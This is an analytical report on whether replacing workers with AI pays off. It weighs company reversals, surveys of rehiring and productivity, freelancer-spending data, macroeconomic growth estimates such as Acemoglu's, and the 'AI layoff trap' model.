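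IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. IBM's total employment had risen because it used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople. Some articles have claimed that IBM dismissed 8,000 human resources staff and hired as many back, apparently by treating an earlier forecast as a layoff. In May 2023 Krishna had told Bloomberg that AI could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office jobs, or roughly 7,800, over five years.

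IBM says its AskHR chatbot handles 94% of routine requests, such as questions about leave, and passes the rest to people. In February 2026 the company said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Junior human resources staff now step in when the chatbot falls short, correct its output and talk to managers. Hiring beginners to oversee the automation also gives IBM a source of experienced staff later.

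Both companies sell AI products like the ones they praise, and neither has published the full cost of the change. Their figures are good evidence that they kept using AI for this work, but weaker evidence of how much they gained.

### Why some companies had to hire again

The reversals may share three causes: rare but costly exceptions, knowledge that nobody had written down, and quality problems that appeared late. Ford had all three. A design flaw may affect one part in thousands and still lead to an expensive recall. Engineers had learned from earlier vehicles which designs tend to fail, and Ford paid for mistakes years after it had finished the design.

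Klarna fits part of this pattern. It had trouble with exceptions and found the problem late, with Siemiatkowski admitting it more than a year after the chatbot's launch, but unwritten knowledge mattered less. Commonwealth Bank fits the pattern least, because it seems to have misjudged how many calls its staff would still have to answer. Such a mistake quickly leads to longer queues and more overtime, which helps explain why the bank reversed course in weeks while Ford took years.

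Employees may also do work that no job description mentions. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employees hold impromptu meetings, notice colleagues' moods and build trust within a team. A firm that lists only a job's formal tasks before automating it will miss this work.

IBM's human resources questions mostly lacked these features. Company policy is already written down, and an employee who gets a wrong answer about leave will often notice and ask again. This explanation fits Salesforce less well, because its customers also bring unusual problems and its support engineers surely know things that aren't in the manual. But unlike a firm that automates everything, Salesforce kept 5,000 people for the half of the work that AI didn't handle.

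Klarna ended up with a similar arrangement, in which AI answers most questions and people take the difficult ones. The three features therefore seem more useful for predicting which work will stay with people than which companies will succeed with AI. This is a reasonable guess at best, because it rests on only five cases.

### How common are reversals?

Surveys give very different answers, largely because they count different things. Robert Half, a staffing agency, surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers, and its *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI have since added them back". Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* describes a similar survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada. SHL, which sells employee assessments, surveyed 2,036 workers in June and July 2026 and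 published the results in October. Visier, which analyses workforce data, used the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025).

| Source | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States | Hiring managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI | Adding back the same or similar roles | 32% |
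| Robert Half, Canada | Hiring managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI | Adding back the same or similar roles | 34% |
| SHL, United States | 1,029 employed adults | Being replaced by AI and asked back by the same employer | 19% |
| SHL, United Kingdom | 1,007 employed adults | Being replaced by AI and asked back by the same employer | 13% |
| Visier | Laid-off employees, whatever the reason | Returning to the same employer | 5.3% |

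Robert Half's 32% applies only to managers who had cut positions, as Dawn Fay, one of the company's executives, told the television station WPXI. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* shortens this to "3 in 10 employers", a much larger group. The share of all employers that restored positions depends on how many had made cuts. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% of whom had reduced headcount. In the Chief Executive survey, 31% of companies had cut jobs because of AI. At these rates, about 6% to 10% of all managers would have cut positions and then restored some.

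The Robert Half figure also counts a manager who cut 20 positions and restored one the same as a manager who restored all 20. A restored position may go to someone other than the person who lost it, perhaps at lower pay or in another country.

SHL surveyed workers, who may not know why their employer let them go. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the survey counted invitations to return, whether or not the person went back. The 19% is a share of all American respondents, but some headlines reported it as a share of workers replaced by AI.

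SHL's result is too high to take literally. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, so 19% would be roughly 30 million. Goldman Sachs has counted only 208,000 announced AI layoffs since May 2023. Announcements miss many cuts, but probably not more than 99% of them. Some respondents may have been thinking of changes to their duties, and people don't always read online survey questions carefully.

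Robert Half and SHL both gain business when employers look for or assess people, so they have a reason to publicise such findings. Visier's figure is more reliable because it comes from employment records, but it covers layoffs of every kind and leaves out positions that firms filled with someone new.

Gartner's forecast for 2029 is that employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI (Tilo, 2026, *AI rebounding will cost more*). This predicted rate is much higher than the one Visier found.

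### Hiring again does not mean the cuts lost money

A firm can rehire many of the workers it cut and still save money. For example, a firm that cuts 100 jobs paying $60,000 each and spends $2 million a year on AI saves $4 million a year. If it then hires 30 people back at $72,000 each, because they now want more money, the saving falls to $1.84 million. The firm could hire back up to 55 people at that wage and still save money.

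The firm would save much less in the first year. If severance cost $15,000 for each of the 100 people and recruitment cost $10,000 for each of the 30, the firm would spend $1.8 million and come out only $40,000 ahead. These invented figures also leave out lost customers and bad work, which could easily turn the saving into a loss.

Managers' reasons for hiring again are also mixed. In the Robert Half survey, 40% of those who restored positions said the jobs needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said they needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. But Hong reports that 39% cited increased business demand, which might also lead a firm to hire when its AI works well.

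Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find jobs, surveyed 600 human resources leaders who had overseen layoffs. Only 8.4% would repeat their AI restructuring without any changes. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* presents this as regret, but leaders can want changes without wishing the layoffs had never happened. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that, in the same survey, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems and another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. More than half had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. Many of these employers had evidently automated some jobs successfully and cut too many others.

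### Which cases become public

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often cuts fail. Journalists like to report embarrassing reversals, and executives like to talk about successes, especially if their company sells the AI software. A firm that saves 3% and gets a few more complaints is unlikely to appear in either kind of story.

Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that some companies hire again quietly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public largely because its staff had a union that took the bank to a tribunal. Employees at other companies may have no one to contest the company's figures.

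Suppose that among 1,000 firms that cut staff for AI, 50 have to reverse the decision, 50 do extremely well and 900 get ordinary results. If the press covers 40% of the reversals, 40% of the great successes and 1% of the ordinary cases, readers will see stories about 20 reversals, 20 great successes and 9 ordinary cases. Reversals would then make up 41% of the stories, although only 5% of the firms reversed their decision.

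Employment records like Visier's avoid most of this problem because they include layoffs that never made the news. To measure reversals, they would also have to show which jobs a firm gave to AI and whether it later hired people, including contractors, to do them.

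## What surveys and statistical studies of firms show

Surveys cover the ordinary firms that press stories leave out. Most of these firms use AI but have not cut staff because of it, so their answers mostly show how AI in general affects productivity. Only a few studies have examined staff cuts or spending shifted from people to AI.

### Did 90% of executives see no effect?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the widely repeated claim that about 90% of executives have seen no effect of AI on productivity. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia.

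Over the previous three years, 89% of firms reported no impact on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee. Most of the remaining 11% reported a gain, so about nine in ten had seen no gain. More than 90% reported no impact on employment. Yotzov and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that "over 80%" saw no impact on either productivity or employment, which probably counts only firms that saw neither effect.

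But the 89% is a share of all the firms, including the 31% that didn't use AI. If none of those non-users saw an effect, about 16% of the firms that used AI did.

Executives chose between no impact, a gain or loss of up to 5%, and a larger gain or loss. Yotzov and colleagues counted small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% across all firms. This figure is rough, and an executive whose firm gained half a percent could easily have missed the gain among changes in demand and answered "no impact".

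The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The survey panels have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but they have much less experience predicting the effects of AI.

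### Where finance executives see gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 finance executives in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond ran the main survey. About 23% of the firms had 500 or more employees, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*.

The team measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker, and they calculated an implied gain from the executives' separate answers about revenue and employment. For example, large firms expected AI to raise their revenue by 1.8% and cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, which implies about 2.5% more revenue per employee. Across all firms, the implied gain was 0.6% in 2025, and executives' forecasts imply 1.8% for 2026.

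Executives perceived much larger gains. For 2025, small firms reported 1.7% more output per worker and large firms 2.1%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is probably due to benefits that haven't reached revenue yet, as in the productivity J-curve. The perceived gains for 2025 do roughly match the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match could also mean that they are optimistic about both years. The difference could also arise because AI speeds up work that never brings in revenue.

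Firms that invested in AI had rated the importance of eight reasons for doing so. To see which firms gained most, the team used a regression to compare firms in the same broad sector that gave the same answers about seven of the reasons but differed on the eighth. The table shows the difference in implied productivity growth, in percentage points, between firms that rated a reason very or extremely important and those that didn't.

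| Reason for investing in AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Reaching or serving customers | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Producing more efficiently | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Reducing labour costs | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Reducing other costs | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the first two reasons had a statistically significant link with productivity in both years. The figures for reducing labour costs could easily be due to chance, but they are imprecise. The 2026 data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 1.4, so they don't rule out a benefit as large as the one from new products.

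Firms that wanted to cut labour costs had also not necessarily done so. Successful cuts would have raised revenue per employee, but the executives said AI had barely changed employment in 2025, so there were few cuts to detect. The typical large firm planned to spend only $258 per employee on AI in 2026. These results suggest that firms using AI to grow saw the first gains, but they offer little evidence about a company that replaces two-fifths of its staff, as Block did.

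### Comparing adopters with other firms

A firm that is already doing well can more easily afford AI. So if firms that use AI are more productive than other firms, they may have been more productive before they adopted it.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank tried to avoid this problem in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that had similar size and investment, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the European firm would. A European firm's success can't have caused its American counterparts to adopt AI, so it shouldn't affect the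 prediction.

Suppose American machine makers use AI much more than American furniture makers, and the economists predict from this that AI adoption in Europe is ten percentage points higher among machine makers than among similar furniture makers. If the European machine makers are 0.4% more productive after the economists allow for other differences, the estimated effect of adopting AI on a firm's productivity is 0.4% / 0.10 = 4%.

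The actual estimate was also 4%. Employment did not fall, and wages were higher at firms that adopted AI. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms.

The method assumes that American firms' AI use is related to European productivity only through European firms' AI use. This would be wrong if, for example, growing world demand for machinery led American machine makers to buy AI and also made European factories busier and more productive. The estimate would then attribute to AI some productivity gains that came from higher demand.

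The economists attribute the gain to capital deepening, or more equipment, software and other capital per worker. If capital accounts for 30% of output, a common assumption, raising output per worker by 4% takes about 14% more capital per worker. Labour productivity can therefore rise by 4% with little or no rise in total factor productivity. Baslandze and colleagues, by contrast, attribute only about 15% of their implied gain to capital, because most firms in their survey rent AI through subscriptions.

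*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also finds that AI raised labour productivity, using a survey in which about 10% of Italian firms were using AI as of 2024. It compares how adopters and other firms changed over the same period, and finds that AI also raised profitability and shifted employment towards higher-skilled jobs. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between the firms, but a firm that expects to grow may adopt AI for that reason, so AI may not have caused all of the gains.

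In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed European Central Bank survey answers from about 6,000 firms in 12 countries in June and December 2025. About 70% used AI, but only 7% described their use as significant. The economists estimated productivity from firms' reported changes in turnover and employment, and found no significant difference on average between AI users and other firms. Among information technology and research firms, however, AI users were more likely to report higher productivity, even if they used AI only a little.

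Ferrando and colleagues also found no sign that firms using AI were reducing their workforce. Firms mainly wanted AI to improve their processes, and reducing personnel costs was a secondary aim. The survey shows associations at one point in time, and only about 400 of the firms were significant users. A 4% gain built up over several years could be hard to see in such data, so the result doesn't disprove the earlier estimate.

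Heavy use of AI may have a different effect from light use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a July study of the largest listed American companies, found a J-curve in profitability among those that had built AI deeply into their processes, meaning that profitability fell and then rose. It found little effect on productivity. Profit can change because of prices or costs unrelated to how much each worker produces, so the J-curve doesn't show that labour productivity also fell and then rose.

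### Staff cuts and returns

Gartner's survey, in which about 80% of large companies had cut staff, is more relevant to replacing workers because it compares the cuts with returns. Gartner (2026) surveyed the 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. All of their companies were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology, so some results concern software older than generative AI.

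Companies with higher returns from the technology were about as likely to have cut staff as those with modest or negative returns. Gartner's Helen Poitevin concluded that "workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If about 80% of the companies with high returns had cut staff, the cuts evidently didn't prevent high returns either. Cuts may also have helped some companies and hurt others, leaving no difference on average. The comparison also treats a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 40%. If the sample of 350 was split evenly between the two groups, the comparison could miss a true difference of up to about eight percentage points.

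The cuts may also have had little to do with AI. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* attributes less than 1% of announced layoffs in the first half of 2025 to productivity gains from AI. It also describes a study of teams that use AI, in which about a third of the teams reported high productivity gains, but none of those gains led to a net reduction in headcount. This is compatible with the 80% figure if the companies cut staff in other teams or for other reasons.

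In the most recent large survey, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Yet 80% of those who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity.

Nearly three-quarters of the people who answered the question about their own productivity were top executives or senior managers. Their impressions could be wrong, like those of the developers in METR's first trial, who thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The profit figure also depends on judgment, since respondents had to estimate how much profit their organisation would have made without AI.

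In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had done so, but 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. Executives' forecasts about AI, including the productivity gains they expect in the other surveys, therefore deserve some caution.

McKinsey also looked at "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and said it had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. Their organisations were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check AI output. But successful organisations may simply have more time and money to redesign work and write rules. There were only 92 high performers, and McKinsey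 sells advice on this kind of redesign.

Other data leave it unclear how much AI has changed employment. In S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026*, the share of firms reporting job losses from AI over the previous 12 months exceeded the share reporting gains by five percentage points, even though most firms' main aim was productivity. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared whole industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear link between AI adoption and employment. Both results could be right if job gains at some firms offset losses at others.

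### Moving money from freelancers to AI

Payment records provide more direct evidence of substitution. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, to follow firms that had hired people through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. The data cover the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that spent money on these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

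Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to the freelance marketplaces in early 2022. Stevens expected the firms that relied most on freelancers to have the most to gain from AI. By late 2025, the top group had cut the share of its spending that went to freelancers by 15 percentage points more than the bottom group, and had raised the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points more.

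Stevens concludes that the top group spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every dollar it cut from freelancer spending, while the next group spent an extra $0.30. The first figure may be slightly too low, since 0.8 divided by 15 gives about $0.05. Even $0.30 would be a large saving if the AI did the same work.

But the firms' own staff also had to write prompts, check the results and fix mistakes. If a firm replaces a $1,000 freelance job with $30 of AI, and an employee paid $50 an hour spends four extra hours on it, the firm saves $770 rather than $970. The saving disappears if the extra work takes more than about 19 hours. Firms already had to brief freelancers and check their work, so replacing freelancers probably adds less checking than replacing employees.

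Some of the fall in freelance spending might have happened without AI. Firms in the middle of a large freelance project in early 2022 would be placed in the top group, then spend less once the project ended. Stevens notes that the top group had spent significantly more in late 2021, so its spending was already falling before ChatGPT.

Replacing freelancers also explains only a small part of the firms' AI spending. The share of total spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85%. Stevens, who works for Ramp, doesn't claim that AI will replace labour overall. The study is good evidence that some firms now buy AI instead of freelance work, but much weaker evidence of how much they save.

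### Which AI the results describe

None of these studies shows which AI models each firm used, so the table lists well-known models available at the time. The dates for the European and American company data are estimates, because annual accounts take about a year to appear.

| Study | Period covered | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | Probably up to 2024 | Older machine learning, then chatbots up to GPT-4o |
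| Stevens | 2021 to September 2025 | From before ChatGPT to GPT-5 |
| Gartner | Survey in July to September 2025 | Claude 4 and GPT-5, plus older automation |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Surveys in June and December 2025 | From o3 and Claude 4 to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | The three years before the winter of 2025–26 | From the first ChatGPT to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 2025, with forecasts for 2026 | From GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
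| Tinkoff and colleagues | The year before May and June 2026 | GPT-5, Claude 4 and their successors up to spring 2026 |

Most of these results therefore describe chatbots and early agents. An executive asked in December 2025 about the past three years had to average over a period that began with the first version of ChatGPT, so the answer is weak evidence of what a firm could do with the agents of late 2026.

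Better models don't automatically lead to better results for firms, though. Models improved a great deal between McKinsey's surveys of mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit stayed at about 37%. That share wouldn't change if a firm's gain grew from 1% of profit to 3%. But the share of high performers, who must have a gain of at least 5%, was also steady, at about 6%.

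### Why the results differ

AI can save individual workers a lot of time while barely raising their firm's output. Gartner found that teams using AI saved about five hours per person per week but spent most of that time on low-value tasks. If a quarter of a firm's employees each save five hours of a 40-hour week, the firm saves about 3% of its total hours. If only a fifth of that time goes into extra work that the firm can sell, its output rises by about 0.6%. The chief executive could then see no effect on sales even though most employees who use AI truthfully say it makes them faster.

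The 4% gain in Europe applies to firms that adopted AI, while the 0.29% in the four-country survey is an average that includes firms that did not. Similarly, Stevens's finding of cheap substitution in freelance work is consistent with little change in overall employment, because freelancers made up such a small share of firms' spending.

It is harder to explain why 91% of American executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity over three years, while the finance executives reported gains of around 2% in 2025 alone. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, whereas Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, which can include reports and code that bring in no money. Baslandze and colleagues also left out executives who answered "not sure", which may have raised their average. Because two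 surveys of American executives from about the same time can differ this much, the exact figure from either is unreliable.

### The missing comparison

These studies compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, or ask whether AI has helped. None of them compares firms that cut staff and made the remaining workers overseers with firms that kept everyone and gave them the same AI. That comparison matters most to a firm deciding whether to replace workers.

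A study comparing AI users with non-users can miss a large difference between firms that keep their staff and firms that turn a smaller staff into overseers. Suppose AI raises output per dollar by 10% at the first group of firms but only 2% at the second. If the groups are the same size, the study would find an average gain of 6%. A manager might take that as support for layoffs, even though the gain was five times as large at firms that avoided them. If the figures were reversed, the average would still be 6% and would not show the advantage of cutting staff.

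Gartner recorded staff cuts but not what the remaining employees did. McKinsey asked whether firms had rules for human checking, but not how many people did the checking or how many errors they caught. Ma's research on employee reviews links layoffs with attitudes to AI but doesn't separate overseers from other workers.

A large firm could make the comparison itself by giving several similar offices the same AI, then choosing at random which ones keep all their staff and which cut some and make the rest overseers. It would need to measure the cost of each correct piece of work, including the AI, checking time and later repairs. The trial would also need to run long enough for hidden mistakes to appear, which might take weeks in a call centre but years in car design.

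## Whether savings at single firms add up to economic growth

A firm that keeps up its output with fewer staff saves money, but that alone doesn't raise national output. If Block makes the same products with 4,000 fewer people, national output rises only when those people produce something elsewhere or Block uses its savings to produce more. Firms' accounts don't record what dismissed workers do next, so economists have to estimate the national effect in other ways.

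### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, one of the two economists behind the term so-so automation. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a short formula:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy that AI affects × average cost saving there

If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem and works best for small changes. Acemoglu's inputs were:

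- AI could do much of the work in tasks that make up about 20% of the economy. This came from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks.
- Using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu borrowed the 23% from a study of computer vision, because nobody had estimated it for language models.
- AI would cut labour costs by 27%, the average from two experiments, one on writing with ChatGPT and one on customer service.
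- Labour made up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so total costs there would fall by 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53% because he expects AI to save less on tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

These inputs describe the AI of 2023. But in June 2026, Acemoglu still put the ten-year gain at about 0.55%, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

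The 27% also comes from experiments in which workers used AI as an aid. Acemoglu notes that such experiments can't show the effects of replacing people, because every participant keeps doing the task. A firm that replaces some workers and has the rest check the AI could save more than 27% or less.

### What larger inputs do to the answer

The first three rows of the table are Acemoglu's own results. The last two use the same formula with larger inputs.

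| Assumption | Share of economy affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Larger savings, from adding a programming experiment | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| AI profitable for 30% of the exposed tasks | 6% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| AI profitable for all of the exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The same, with labour costs down 64% | 20% | 34% | 6.8% |

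The 23% figure is the input most likely to be out of date. If AI became profitable for every exposed task, the gain would more than quadruple, even if the savings on each task were no larger than in the early experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a far larger gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. The productivity effect is projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers.

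This calculation overstates the gain. It leaves out Acemoglu's step of asking where AI would be profitable, and it treats a 175% rise in productivity as a 175% fall in labour cost. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour reduces the labour cost of each unit by 64%. Correcting this second error lowers the gain to about 7%, which is still ten times Acemoglu's figure. The gain would be somewhat larger if customers bought more of the services that became cheaper.

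Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* also gets 1.8% a year, using Claude's own estimates of how much time it saves people. The company acknowledges that it didn't count the time people spend on a task outside the conversation with Claude. It later cut the estimate roughly in half to account for tasks Claude fails at, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. In requests sent through other companies' software, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take over five hours. Newer models should fail less often, which would raise the estimate.

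Other economists' estimates fall in between. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also reworked Acemoglu's formula using their own reading of the evidence. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists their overall range as 0.68 to 1.3 points, the low end of which is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which forecasts of AI's effect on labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

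Some critics object to what the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Acemoglu's own list of four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers two of them, taking over tasks from people and helping people do their tasks. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, and new tasks and products. He also excluded faster scientific discovery because he didn't expect it to have large effects within ten years. If AI helps a company design a drug that nobody could have designed before, no existing task becomes cheaper, so the formula doesn't count the benefit.

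Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter most. He told Fortune that podcasts greatly increased demand for news, and that AI would do more good by making new services possible than by speeding up old ones. He also said that very large gains from automation alone would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become in the next few years, which can't be determined from the formula.

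### So-so automation

Suppose a firm pays a worker $20 to do a task, and AI can do it for $19, including the cost of checking. The firm saves $1 by replacing the worker. The table shows how the effect on the country depends on what the worker does next, assuming that the computers, electricity and labour behind the AI could have produced something else of equal value.

| What the worker does next | Change in national output if AI costs $19 | If AI costs $4 |
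|---|---|---|
| Work worth $20 | +$1 | +$16 |
| Work worth $15 | −$4 | +$11 |
| No work | −$19 | −$4 |

The firm gains $1 in every row of the first column, even when the country loses $19. When the AI costs $4, the country gains even if the worker moves to a considerably worse job.

Cheaper AI also makes it easier for the worker to find a new job. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe two opposing effects of automation on workers. It takes tasks away from them, but it also lowers costs, which leaves customers or owners with more money to spend on things that other people make. If AI does the task for $19, the worker loses the whole task, but the saving provides only $1 of new spending to create other work.

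So-so automation can spread widely without producing much growth. If firms replaced people in tasks that make up a tenth of the economy and saved 5% on each, total factor productivity would rise by only 0.5%. Checking costs make such small savings more likely, because an AI that costs $2 per task still saves little if checking and repairs cost another $17.

### The AI layoff trap

Dismissed workers also have less to spend. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University argue that this can lead firms to replace more people than is good for their own profits. They model an industry of identical competing firms. Each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, but the drop in that worker's spending is spread across all the firms.

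In their example, AI costs 30% of the wage. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost income through new work or benefits. With a wage of $100 per task, replacing a worker saves the firm $70. The industry's lost sales are

share of income spent in the industry × share of lost income not replaced × wage = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

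If there are 100 firms, each loses 35 cents of sales, so the competitors of the firm that replaced the worker bear nearly all of the loss. Block, whose layoffs Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention, would likewise lose little in sales if 4,000 former employees stopped using Cash App.

In the model, each task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. Suppose the cost of adapting the work to AI rises steadily from near zero for the first task to $100 for the last. With many competitors, each firm automates until the next task costs $70 to adapt, which happens at 70% of tasks. If the firms decided together, they would also count the $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Competition therefore makes them automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profit.

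If the firms automate 70% of tasks, they gain nothing overall. Each automated task saves $70, but adapting it costs an average of $35 and the industry loses $35 in sales. Workers' total income falls by 49%, compared with about 25% if the firms had stopped at 35% of tasks.

Knowing this doesn't help a single firm, because its competitors' layoffs would reduce its sales whether or not it kept its own workers. A voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the lost sales that fall on other firms, which is almost $35 here. A tax on profits wouldn't change the firms' decisions, because the most profitable choice before the tax would still be the most profitable after it.

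### How realistic is the trap?

The result depends heavily on how much of their lost income dismissed workers replace. The next table varies this share and keeps the example's other numbers the same.

| Lost income that workers replace | Tasks that competing firms automate | Tasks automated at the highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
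| 120% | 70% | 80% |

If laid-off workers replace all of their lost income, the trap disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because much of the workers' extra spending goes to competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think either outcome is unlikely, since research on earlier layoffs found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

So far there is little sign that AI has left large numbers of people without work. The SIEPR brief found that between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. But unemployment rates don't show whether people took worse-paid jobs, and the trap would still exist if they did.

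The basic model also fixes each firm's output. AI can make production cheaper, but it can't increase or improve what the firm produces. When spending falls, prices fall and the industry sells the same quantity. People who still have jobs can then buy the same goods for less, a benefit that the comparison of profits and wages doesn't include. The trap therefore better supports the claim that firms and workers can lose money than the claim that the country will produce less. In an extension where AI also raises output, the problem gets worse, because each firm tries to take customers from the others and these efforts cancel out.

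In the basic model, owners also spend nothing in the industry. In reality, they spend or invest some of their extra profit, which replaces part of the lost demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that accounting for this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The model has no central bank, which could cut interest rates if people spent too little. In December 2026, economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to between 4% and 4.25%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Fed would be unlikely to raise rates if AI layoffs were already causing a serious shortage of spending across the economy. The trap could still affect particular industries or towns, or become a national problem if layoffs grew much larger.

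### What American productivity figures show

On January 7, 2026, the research firm Oxford Economics argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster. It generally wasn't, though the firm acknowledged that new technologies often take years to raise productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*).

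The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Later figures were just as erratic, so one strong quarter is weak evidence that savings at single firms add up to economic growth.

| Quarter | Annual rate, first estimate | Annual rate, revised | Growth on a year earlier |
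|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | – | 1.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The revised figures for the end of 2025 come from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then raised the estimate to 2.4% on December 8. By this steadier measure, productivity is growing at a healthy pace but did not speed up during 2026. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter while the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. Reuters suggests that rising productivity could explain how both happened.

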